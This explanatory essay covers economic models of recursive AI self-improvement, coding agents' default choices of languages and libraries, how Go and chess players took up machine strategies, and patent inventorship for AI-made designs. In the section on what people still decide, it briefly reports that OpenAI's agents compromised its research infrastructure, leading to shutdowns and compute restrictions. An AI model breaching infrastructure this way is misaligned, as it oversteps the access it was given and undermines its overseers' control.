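AI progress can double in speed and then hold steady. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when it would instead keep accelerating, even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help people find still better algorithms. But the easiest improvements usually come first and later ones take more effort, which weakens this loop.

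Their model uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms, C the capability of the models, and I the amount of improvement researchers add to A each year. The acceleration sustains itself if

(elasticity of I to A) + (elasticity of I to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

The first term describes how past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and the product describes the feedback loop through AI. If they total 0.9, then after efficiency rises by 10%, the improvement researchers add each year is about 9% larger. Because this yearly improvement has grown by less than efficiency itself, the percentage growth rate falls. With a total of 1.2, the yearly improvement would rise by about 12% and the growth rate would increase.

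In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the first term has been well below 1. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of their own gains. That is about three fifths of what the loop would need, though they see signs that the loop is getting stronger.

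Both percentages are rough. The 9% depends on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts, and no company publishes how much computing its research agents use. METR's later finding of a doubling doesn't contradict the estimate, because Anthropic was still adding people and computers, and its headcount has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. Cotra writes in her subtitle that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds", but the September estimate suggests that acceleration was not yet compounding.

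AI might also speed up progress only temporarily. For example, a program that already uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with faster code, and less with designing new kinds of model. Further progress in the first area would then soon depend on progress in the second. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because its view changed several times during the assessment.

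### What people still decide

OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Its data give some support for the first claim, since high-level planning makes up a very small share of the text its agents write. But a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so that small share could still include important choices.

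People also control the computers. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August it restricted work on its Astra model, which showed signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power for models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%.

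Researchers moved most of that power to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the drop, so the total in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by only about 2%. The rule about one model therefore mostly redirected computing power instead of reducing it. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown while the company described its progress.

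A laboratory can use a model to help build the next one without releasing it to the public. The Indian Express reports that METR examined three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October. Employees were already using the company's most capable internal model in their work.

In both companies, people stated the main problem of building a more capable model. They also wrote many of the evaluators, including the correctness checks for the training code and the rubric for the April experiment. Epoch AI supplied the scale for the automation index, but Claude did the rating. Agents responded to people's requests by producing much of the code and some of the ideas. Tests, automatic reviewers and engineers rejected faulty code, and people decided which results would go into a new model.

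Customers get the released models, including any improvements the agents helped make, but the methods behind those improvements mostly stay inside the company. Anthropic removed many of the details from METR's report so that competitors couldn't copy them.

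## Which languages and libraries coding models choose

When a company releases a model, the model's usual technical choices spread to the company's customers. If a customer asks a coding agent to "add a database" without naming a product, the agent picks one, installs it and writes code that depends on it. For a new project, it may also choose the programming language, outside services and libraries (packages of ready-made code).

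A coding model learns to write code by continuing existing programs, so it tends to choose the languages and libraries that many of them use. Later training rewards some answers more than others, which can strengthen or weaken this tendency. Companies rarely disclose what code they train on, so outsiders study these tendencies by asking models many open-ended questions and counting how often they choose each language or library.

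### Python by default

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models used Python for 90 to 97% of the programming problems in six sets that named no language.

The researchers then chose five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, such as a trading platform that must react very quickly. They asked each model 100 times to write the first code for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, or 58%. No model used Rust, which is much faster than Python.

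When asked to list the best languages for these projects, the models put the language they had used most at the top in only 7 of the 40 cases. A user might therefore get a more suitable program by asking for a recommendation first and then telling the model to follow it.

The amount of Python in public code may not fully explain why coding models choose Python so often. Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's code should contain plenty of other languages. Twist and colleagues suspect that companies favour Python when selecting training data or during later training.

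The library experiments used 525 Python tasks. The models used NumPy, a library for numerical work, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. When asked to start a web server, the models used Flask, released in 2010, in 88% of answers and FastAPI, released in 2018, in 9%. Yet FastAPI had been gaining stars on GitHub much faster than Flask.

Each model used 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks, which looks normal because the reference solutions used 34. Twist and colleagues also see a lack of diversity in these numbers, but the evidence from NumPy and Flask is stronger.

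All eight models are now old. Even among them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose FastAPI more often than Flask, by 48% to 39%.

### What Claude Code installs

*What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) tested newer models inside a working agent. The researchers set up four small starter projects and wrote 100 prompts in 20 categories. None of the prompts named a tool; one was "how do i deploy this?" Three Claude models answered each suitable prompt three times, and the researchers reset the project after every answer. Of 2,430 answers, 2,073 had a clear main choice.

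They repeated the test in June with two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* compares the results:

| Task | Most common choice, February models | Most common choice, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic building and testing | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Ready-made buttons and menus | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
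| Keeping track of a web page's data | Zustand, 65% | TanStack Query, 53% |
| Caching (storing results for reuse) | Redis, 42% | Its own code, 57% |
| Logging users in | Its own code, 48% | Its own code, 64% |
| Switching features on for some users | Its own code, 69% | Its own code, 71% |

Some of the Fable percentages rest on few answers, including 21 for payments and 28 for caching.

In February the agent wrote its own code instead of using an outside tool in 252 cases, or 12%. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these by hand and found that about 80% were clearly the agent's own work, so the true share may be nearer 10%. With the same prompts, the share rose to 21.4% for Fable 5 and 20.5% for Opus 4.8.

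This was often a reasonable choice. Fable explained that a cache in the program's own memory suited a project that ran as a single process, and it named Redis as the eventual replacement for all 16 caches it built itself. In another case it wrote its own login system because the service Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". But these were tiny new projects, and a larger one might need the outside tool from the start.

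In the tests, models also didn't simply copy whatever was most popular. Redux, long a leading tool for managing a web page's data, was never the main choice in either round. Fable chose the newer database tool Drizzle over Prisma by 13 to 1. Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they can't tell whether a favourite is better or just more common in the training data.

So the newer models still concentrate on a few tools, though some of the favourites have changed. These tests can't show whether Python is still the default language, because every starter project already had a language.

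### Other agents, other languages

In July 2026, Ong and Vikati put the same 60 questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 (*What Kimi K3 & GLM-5.2 Actually Choose*). In English, the three models mostly agreed. About 96% of the Chinese models' main choices were Western tools, and Kimi K3 recommended building on Claude more often than on any other language model. When the researchers asked the same questions in Chinese, the answers changed. The models' preferences therefore depend partly on the language of the request, and a developer in Shanghai may get different tools by asking in English instead of Chinese.

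*The Invisible Hand* (2025) examined which companies' services seven models chose in 20,026 pieces of Python code. For speech recognition, more than 78.7% of the programs used Google. The average Gini index for that task was 0.91, where 0 means every provider has an equal share and a value close to 1 means one provider has nearly everything.

Agents working on established projects seem less uniform in their choices. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents added a new library in only 1.3% of their proposed changes. The 2,128 additions involved 1,119 different libraries, and the study concludes that agents don't rely on a small preferred set. But the totals would be the same if one library accounted for 1,010 additions, nearly half, and the other 1,118 appeared once each. The share of the most common library for each kind of task would be more informative.

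Existing code probably explains some of the difference. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four agents on features that could be written in more than one equivalent way. For one feature, each agent used a dictionary lookup 14 or 15 times when it had no relevant code to follow, but never when the surrounding code did it another way.

### How a small lead could grow

Public code now includes a lot of model-written code, and later models learn from it. A library could therefore gain users mainly because it already had more of them. Twist and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop. Models' preference for model-written text could create a similar loop in research papers.

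Take two equally good libraries, A with 60% of current use and B with 40%. Suppose a model recommends each one in proportion to its share raised to the power 1.5. A's share of the recommendations is then

0.6^1.5 / (0.6^1.5 + 0.4^1.5) ≈ 0.65

If all new code follows the model, and the next model learns only from that new code, A's share rises to about 65% after the first round, 71% after the second and 80% after the third. A newcomer that started with a 5% share against a single rival would fall to about 1.2% after one round.

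The result depends heavily on the power, which is invented for this example. At a power of 1 the shares would stay at 60% and 40%, and at a lower power they would move closer together. The example also assumes that nobody chooses independently. If people wrote half of the new code and kept picking A at its current share, A would rise only to 62%, then 65%, then 69%. Older code in the training data would slow the change further.

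Users can break the loop by naming the library they want, in the request or in a file of standing instructions for the agent. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) is a plan for testing how well such files work and whether agents given a general instruction to use outside libraries all pick the same ones.

An agent that searches the web while it works can find a library released after its training ended, especially if the library has documentation that a model can easily use. Agents also make early choices easier to reverse, as Bun's move from Zig to Rust showed. And model developers can change what they reward, so a leading language or library can lose its place from one model to the next.

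### Has adoption changed?

If models were entrenching the most popular languages and libraries, those languages should be extending their lead and new libraries should be struggling. Python's rise to first place on GitHub in 2024 fits this, but the growth of AI and data science, where people already used Python, could also explain it.

Developers may also choose a popular language because models write it better. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) tested models on different languages and frameworks (libraries that give a program its basic structure) and found that they did better with the popular ones. The tests included 135,495 on algorithmic problems. The study doesn't show how much AI has added to the advantage that popular tools already had.

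Download figures come closer to measuring what people use. According to a press article quoted in *Who cleans up after the vibe coding party*, a group led by the economist Miklós Koren tested six coding models and found that the packages the models often recommended had large increases in downloads. This doesn't show that the models caused the increase, because a good library may attract both recommendations and users.

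Download counts also include downloads by automatic systems, which may download the same package every time they test a program. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026), a study of what makes people download software, had to sort downloads by the program that requested them to separate people from bots. The two will become harder to tell apart as agents install more packages themselves.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that the number of new packages on PyPI, the main site for Python libraries, turned upward. The result held with the assumed turning point moved to nearby dates. But publishing a package is much easier than getting people to use it, as Demirer and colleagues found with new apps.

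Drizzle's success with Fable suggests that models can still favour a newer tool. There is good evidence that models prefer certain tools, but only weak evidence that these preferences have changed what people use more widely. A sudden change in a model's favourites would offer a better test. If TanStack Query gained on Zustand in projects built with Fable, but not in similar projects built by hand or with other agents, the model would be the likely cause.

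### Does "vibe coding" kill open source?

A library can suffer even if agents often choose it. Most libraries are open source, so anyone may read, use and change the code for free. The people who maintain them may earn money or a reputation when users visit the project's website, read its documentation and discover a paid product, but a user whose agent reads the documentation may never visit the site.

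Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of this problem. Users choose a package and then decide whether to work with it directly or through AI. The share who use AI is

v = ζ^θ / (1 + ζ^θ)

where ζ is how productive the AI route is compared with the direct one, and θ is how readily users switch between them. If the two are equally productive, half the users choose AI. If AI is a third more productive and θ is 3, about 70% do.

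At first, only developers use AI. Their costs fall while users still visit the projects, so more projects appear and average quality rises. Later, users switch to AI too. In the main version of the model, maintainers earn nothing from people who use their work through AI, so at v = 0.7 their income per user falls by 70%. AI cuts the cost of development by only about 12%, and Koren and colleagues calculate that developers would start fewer projects if income fell by more than about 11%.

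In the long run, the number of shared packages also falls by 70%. With the paper's preferred values, the formulas imply that users end up about 36% worse off, even though AI has made each package easier to use.

The title is stronger than this result, which depends on how maintainers get paid. The number of new projects could hold steady if 84% of maintainers' income came from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants and company contracts. It could also hold steady if each AI user brought in at least 84% as much money as a direct user. Koren and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share revenue with maintainers according to use, as Spotify does with musicians. AI companies already record much of the necessary data.

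*Will "Vibe Coding" Kill Open Source?*, a developer's reply, calls the paper's premise "shaky" and doubts that so many projects rely on contact with their users. Many maintainers work on their projects for an employer or without pay, so they would lose little money if visits stopped. Koren and colleagues accept that companies and foundations provide substantial funding, but say it is well short of 84% in many parts of open source. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about where the money comes from, which researchers could measure for each project.

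Some of the model's other numbers are rough. For example, its estimate of how easily users replace one package with another comes from a study of video games, because no direct estimate exists for open source. The model also assumes that agents keep using libraries, but when Fable writes its own cache, the maintainers of a caching library lose the download as well as the visit.

Maintainers also complain about the contributions that AI users send them, which still take a lot of work to review, as Saffron points out in *Your vibe coded slop PR is not welcome* (2025). Koren and colleagues cite the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who reported that 20% of the security reports he received in 2025 were worthless AI output. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, says he has noticed an increase in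 such submissions.

AI can also help maintainers. In a forum thread that shares the paper's title, *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, one member of an open-source community argued that AI lets experienced developers with little spare time contribute more. Another replied that most people who use it submit work they haven't thought through, and that he suspends offenders for 24 hours.

### Trying to influence the choice

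If an agent's choice can bring a product thousands of users, the product's makers have a reason to influence that choice. Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's studies, sells them help with this. It measures how often agents choose a product and tests whether documentation changes help agents use it more successfully. The company therefore benefits when tool makers worry about agents, though it publishes its methods and many of their limits. Its website also includes a file written for language models, with links to plain-text versions of its pages.

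Amplifying has little evidence that such efforts work. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 agreed 95% of the time on whether to use an outside tool, but only 80% of the time on which one. Amplifying concludes that the choice of brand isn't fixed and that good documentation can get a model to choose a particular tool. But the two models could also differ because of their later training, which a tool maker can't change. The company's public product demonstrations use hypothetical customers.

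The simplest advice is to remove the sign-up step, since an agent can't create an account for a user. That could help, judging by the Supabase case, but it favours tools that are easy for an agent to install, which may not be the best ones for the user.

Making a product look popular is an older tactic. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* tested whether apparent popularity leads people to download Python packages. It compared 4,814 treated packages with 19,102 others, and its subtitle reports a "(non)-impact". Agents might respond differently if they search for popular tools.

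The companies that make the agents have the most direct influence. Amplifying reports that OpenAI's agent Dots builds apps on OpenAI's platform by default instead of using outside services. OpenAI has also agreed to buy the Python tools Ruff and uv, and Anthropic owns Bun. But a company's model doesn't always choose the tools the company owns. Fable chose Bun's competitor pnpm to install packages in 67% of cases.

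### Who decides which tools a program uses

The user stated the problem, usually in a few words, without naming the tools, and often no evaluator was available to choose between tools. An agent can test whether a program works, but a web server may pass the same tests with Flask or FastAPI. The model's choice then depends on the data its developers selected and the answers they rewarded.

The model produced the candidates and made the first selection, which users and maintainers could overrule. Most candidates were tools that people had written and made popular, but a growing share were the model's own code. In Go projects, the merge rate for agents' proposed changes was more than 50% lower when they added a new library.

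A library spreads as agents install it in one project after another, and perhaps further when a later model learns from those projects. When its maintainers fix a bug, everyone who updates gets the fix. A cache that an agent writes itself can also end up in thousands of programs, but each copy has to be fixed separately.

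## How people take up strategies found by machines in Go, chess and the laboratory

Go is a good place to see whether people take up what machines find, because professional players have to play without a program's help and can use a machine's idea only once they have learned it. When a coding agent picks a library, by contrast, the developer can use it without learning anything about it.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017), a post on DeepMind's website, reports that a year later players of all levels were testing new moves and strategies the program had inspired. By then the public could download strong Go programs, and professionals began to train with them.

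### What changed in professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, to score 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021 (*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*). A move's score was 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the chance of winning after KataGo's own choice and the chance after the player's move. If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance and the player's move gave 52%, the player scored 97.

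The quality of play in Go hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's win. Players also began making their first move outside recorded sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, such new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, which almost closed the gap.

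To test whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves, Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total, and found that the rest had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though 99% of games have entered a new sequence by move 21. This second test is weaker, because a player can memorise a pattern for one corner of the board and use it in a position that is new as a whole.

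Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied these corner patterns, which players call joseki, counting the first eight moves in a corner as one pattern. After the programs arrived, a pattern that had almost never appeared before became the most common and soon made up 18.7% of the total. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose from 8–13% to 37%. A standard index of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to players choosing evenly among 20 patterns instead of 200.

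Go players can produce more new sequences even while using fewer corner patterns. A board has four corners, so players who all use the same few patterns can still combine them in new ways.

The strongest players changed the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns that the top tenth of professionals started, and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth started. Choi and colleagues think this is because programs show which move is better without explaining why, and the best players are better at working out the reason. The best players may also spend more time with the programs, which game records wouldn't show.

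### The same changes over four centuries

In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) examined 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, to see how far programs like AlphaGo, whose style commentators called alien, had changed human play. The mix of opening moves changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace soon fell back to what it had been before AlphaGo, and no new family of openings appeared. Players had changed their openings far more in the early 20th century, when young professionals such as Go Seigen tried radically new ones.

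Beheim concludes that AlphaGo would have seemed totally alien to players of the feudal era, but wasn't necessarily revolutionary in 2016. Later programs that learned without human games also arrived at many of the openings people already used. However, Beheim mainly measured the first two moves, which can stay the same while the corner patterns that follow them change.

Some of the shift may have begun before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured "strategic tension", which is high when the fates of separate groups of stones and disputed areas depend on one another. Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and stayed high. A general improvement in play doesn't explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger.

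Cerioli and colleagues link the early part of the rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, which appeared around 2006. But those programs were still much weaker than professionals, so it isn't clear why top players would have copied them. The paper's title gives AI more credit than the timing supports.

The best human Go players are still weaker than the machines. Lantz's *go lives* describes a match in which Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo two games to one, but only with a handicap worth roughly one extra move at the start.

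### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Go players mostly had to work out for themselves what the programs were doing. In chess, researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and teach them to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported that the program's neural network contained many human chess concepts, although it had not been trained on human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

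AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a weighted sum of those numbers that is higher along the line of play AlphaZero chooses than along worse lines. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn to use it from examples and if it captured something present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

Four grandmasters then took part, three of them with ratings of 2700 to 2800, close to the top of world chess. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

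| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle the grandmaster put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which invited a black pawn to attack it, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and in one line White could exploit this a few moves later by sacrificing the queen. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles on this concept, but found it in two of the four later ones.

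Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle rejected AlphaZero's choice in a later one.

The total rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. That is encouraging, but the fourth player improved by only one puzzle, and the second set may have been easier. A comparison group that tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's moves would have helped to show whether it was. The scores could also understate what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues did not test whether the grandmasters could pass the ideas on to others.

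### A game that rewards early losses

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested whether a machine's strategy could pass from person to person after the machine had gone. They designed a game in which players make ten moves between 12 points joined by links. Each link pays 0, 100, 200 or 400 points or costs 50, and players see only the links that lead out of the point they are on. The 400-point links can be reached only after at least three losses. At best, the two main strategies earn

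- avoiding losses: 10 × 200 = 2,000 points
- taking three losses first: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650 points.

Nobody played the same network of points twice, so memorising a route was useless.

The researchers recruited 1,155 people online and divided them into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were small neural networks that had trained for about five minutes. The networks could see no further ahead than people could, and in training they too had settled on avoiding losses before they found the better strategy.

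People in the first generation practised on six networks and then recorded their solutions to four more. Each later player went through these steps:

1. She practised alone on two networks.
2. She saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. She knew that some players might be machines, but not which.
3. On each of four networks, she watched that player's moves, repeated them and then tried the network herself.
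4. She recorded her own solutions to four new networks for the next generation. Part of her bonus depended on how well the people who learned from her did.

One of the 600 people in the human-only populations found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine, based only on scores. At least one person in each of these 15 populations then mastered the strategy, and it lasted to the final generation in nine of them.

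Many learners understood what they were doing. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30 to 50% of people wrote notes about taking losses on purpose, though the next generation never saw these notes. One advised, "Take a loss for the first three moves". Someone who had stuck to the positive links wrote that choosing the negative ones "makes no sense, after all".

The test for whether the strategy lasted was easy to meet. The strategy counted as present if a generation's best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one person in eight was enough. The mixed populations' average lead over the human-only ones also shrank, from about 405 points among the first learners to 229 in the last generation. With more generations, more populations might have lost the strategy.

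### Why it matters whom people copy

Brinkmann and colleagues, who study machines as a source of cultural change, started from the view that a machine's strategy must meet three conditions to have a lasting effect on how people solve problems. It must be hard for people to find, or the machine adds nothing. People must be able to learn it and show it to others. It must also be visibly better, so that learners know whom to copy.

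The researchers had to adjust the game until it met these conditions. In pilot versions, people found simple strategies without help and couldn't learn ones that needed a long, exact sequence of moves. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's strategy can last when the conditions hold, but not how often they hold elsewhere.

In a simulation that explored a wider range of conditions, machines were 1,000 times as likely as people to discover the best strategy. When learners copied the best scorer they saw, adding machines could spread the strategy to half of the final generation, even if people almost never discovered it. When learners copied someone at random, adding machines made no difference to whether it spread that far.

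In the experiment, three of the eight players are machines, so a learner who copies at random picks a machine 37.5% of the time. A learner who sees five of the eight and chooses by score has at least one machine to choose from 98% of the time, since only one of the 56 possible groups of five has none. Choosing by score can also keep a strategy from dying out when only one player in eight still knows it. That player will be among the five candidates for an average of five of the next eight learners. With random copying, an average of only one of the eight would learn from that player.

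The result depends on the researchers' cutoff of half the population. Random copying from three machines in eight can't by itself spread a strategy that far, so the machines' effect disappears by that standard even if a few learners still use the strategy.

### When the benefits are slow to show

The typical participant finished in under 14 minutes and got an exact score for every network. Go also offers quick feedback, because a program can estimate the chance of winning after any move. But the merits of many technologies take years to appear, so people have no score to go by when they choose whom to copy. A software library may work well until its maintainers stop fixing it, and a building material may crack after decades.

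People may instead rely on reputation. Beheim describes how Go Seigen, by then one of the most respected players of the century, criticised a particular move in 1996. The move had been growing in popularity and had a decent record of wins, but it vanished from professional play soon afterwards. A machine with a strong reputation could similarly make a poor idea popular or a good one unpopular.

The losses in the experiment were also small, since one 400-point link more than made up for all three. But a company that loses money for three years while following a machine's plan may go bankrupt before the plan pays off.

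### Learning an idea and using a machine's output

AlphaFold, another DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins. Brinkmann and colleagues contrast it with AlphaGo, saying that scientists use AlphaFold's results but have not yet gained new intuitions from them. This is their judgement, and they did not test biologists. But a biologist could plausibly look up a thousand of AlphaFold's predictions without getting better at predicting shapes unaided.

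The players in the experiment could apply what they had learned to new networks long after the machines were gone. If AlphaFold disappeared, biologists would keep its stored predictions but would need another program for a new protein. But a tool can spread an idea that nobody can learn. People have to pass a skill on to one another, and in six populations the strategy was lost in the process.

People who understand an idea can change it, as mathematicians did with AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices. The method can also spread as a tool, since a programmer can call a routine that uses it without understanding the method.

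Even when people understand a machine's strategies, their own choices can become less varied. Go players learned from the programs and converged on a few corner patterns. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists' adoption of AI tools has also shrunk the range of topics they study, by 4.63%, because those who use AI move towards subjects with plenty of data.

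People may first use a machine's idea as a tool and later learn to apply it themselves. Chess programs had been stronger than people for about two decades before Schut and colleagues taught AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters. People might learn from AlphaFold in a similar way, if its predictions rest on simple enough patterns.

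## Who owns, and who is credited with, what a machine designed

Nobody owns an opening in Go, so any player who learns one from a program may use it. The inventor of a new valve or antenna, however, can apply for a patent. She publishes how to make and use the invention, and in return the state lets her stop others from making, using or selling it, usually for up to 20 years from the application.

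The right to a patent starts with the inventor, who often has to transfer it to an employer. If the law recognises no inventor, the company whose machine produced the design has no right to receive. It can publish the design and let competitors use it, keep it secret, or name an employee as the inventor and risk an objection. Secrecy would work for a scheduling rule inside a data centre but not for an antenna that any buyer can measure. The rules on inventorship therefore affect whether other people can read about an idea, license it or have to rediscover it.

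### A beacon and a drinks container

Stephen Thaler, an American technologist, built an AI system called DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience. According to Jones Day's *Federal Circuit Affirms Patent Inventors Must Be Human, Not AI* (2022), he used it to generate a light beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention, and a drinks container based on fractal geometry. He named DABUS as the only inventor on the patent applications because, he said, neither he nor anyone else had met the usual criteria for being an inventor. He wanted the patents to go to him as the machine's owner.

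The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) refused to accept an AI system as an inventor, and the Federal Circuit, the court that hears US patent appeals, upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). US law defines an inventor as an "individual", which the judges held means a human being. They pointed out that Congress also used "himself or herself", not "itself", in the statement of belief that an inventor must swear to. According to Inside Global Tech's *Federal Circuit Rules That Under the Patent Act an Inventor Must Be* (2022), the judges left open whether an AI system can contribute to the conception of an invention.

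The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler, in December 2023. British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention, which the judges took to mean a person. Thaler also argued that he owned whatever DABUS invented because he owned DABUS, as the owner of a cow owns its calf. The judges replied that this rule applies to physical property, not to inventions. They added that the case might well have gone differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as his tool.

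In June 2024 the German Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor, but it accepted a form that named Thaler and added that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. The judges reasoned that no known system looks for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence, so there is always a person to name. The ruling makes a German patent easier to get, but it doesn't settle how little a person can do and still count as the inventor.

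South Africa granted Thaler a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor. Its patent office checks the paperwork but doesn't examine the invention, and it gave no reasoned decision on whether a machine can invent. An Australian judge also accepted DABUS as an inventor that year, arguing that "inventor", like "dishwasher", can refer to a person or a machine. Five judges of the same court overturned his ruling in 2022.

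### What a person who used AI must show

Most companies want to know whether an engineer who used a machine can be the inventor, and have no wish to name the machine itself. In February 2024 the USPTO told its examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to the invention, a question it adapted from the Pannu factors, a test from a 1998 case for deciding which members of a team are joint inventors. A person might qualify by writing a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution, but not by only giving an AI system a problem.

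The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew that approach in November 2025. The Office reasoned that an AI system is not a person, so an engineer who works only with AI has no possible co-inventor. The Pannu factors, which test for joint inventorship, now apply only when two or more people take part. The Office classes AI systems with laboratory equipment and databases, as tools that may "generate ideas" for a human inventor.

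The remaining test is conception, which is the same for all inventions. The inventor must have formed "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be specific and settled, "not just a general goal or research plan", and clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research or experiments.

Patent lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Rich and Borella (2025) call it a "point of emphasis" because both versions rest on the same court decisions, though they expect examiners to be more willing to grant patents. Garg and Chagoya Cortés (2026) call it "a significant policy shift" in a March newsletter article, *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*. Taken literally, the new text is stricter for someone working alone with AI. The 2024 version required that person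 to have made a significant contribution, while the new one requires them to have had the whole invention in mind.

### One page and a valve

Suppose an engineer wants a valve that shuts by itself when a washing-machine hose bursts. She writes a one-page specification requiring the valve to close within a second if the flow exceeds 20 litres a minute, fit a standard hose, use no electricity and cost less than a dollar. A coding agent with design software returns a design for a flexible disc with three curved slots. A strong flow bends the disc, which closes the slots. She tests the valve, finds that it works and applies for a patent.

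A patent ends with claims, which list the features, called limitations, that define what nobody else may make. For this valve, the limitations are the flexible disc, the three curved slots and the way the slots close when the disc bends. Her page mentions none of them and describes only what the valve should achieve. That looks very much like a "general goal", so on the most natural reading she did not conceive the valve. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to make sure that at least one person conceived every limitation they claim.

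She can argue that the conception was hers, because once she had read the agent's design, she knew every feature and could describe it exactly. If she had learned all this from a colleague, the colleague would be the inventor, but the Office treats the agent as equipment, and nobody else has a better claim. The guidance doesn't address whether an idea that an AI system supplied in full can become the user's own conception when she understands it. The court decisions it relies on involve people who got information or help from other people and still did the inventing themselves.

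Her position would be much stronger if she had thought of the bending disc and the closing slots, and the agent had only worked out their sizes. The same distinction would matter for the processor that Verkor's agent designed from 219 words, because those words specified the number of stages but none of the circuits. The evolved NASA antenna is a harder case because its engineers decided it would have four identical bent arms but did not choose their shape.

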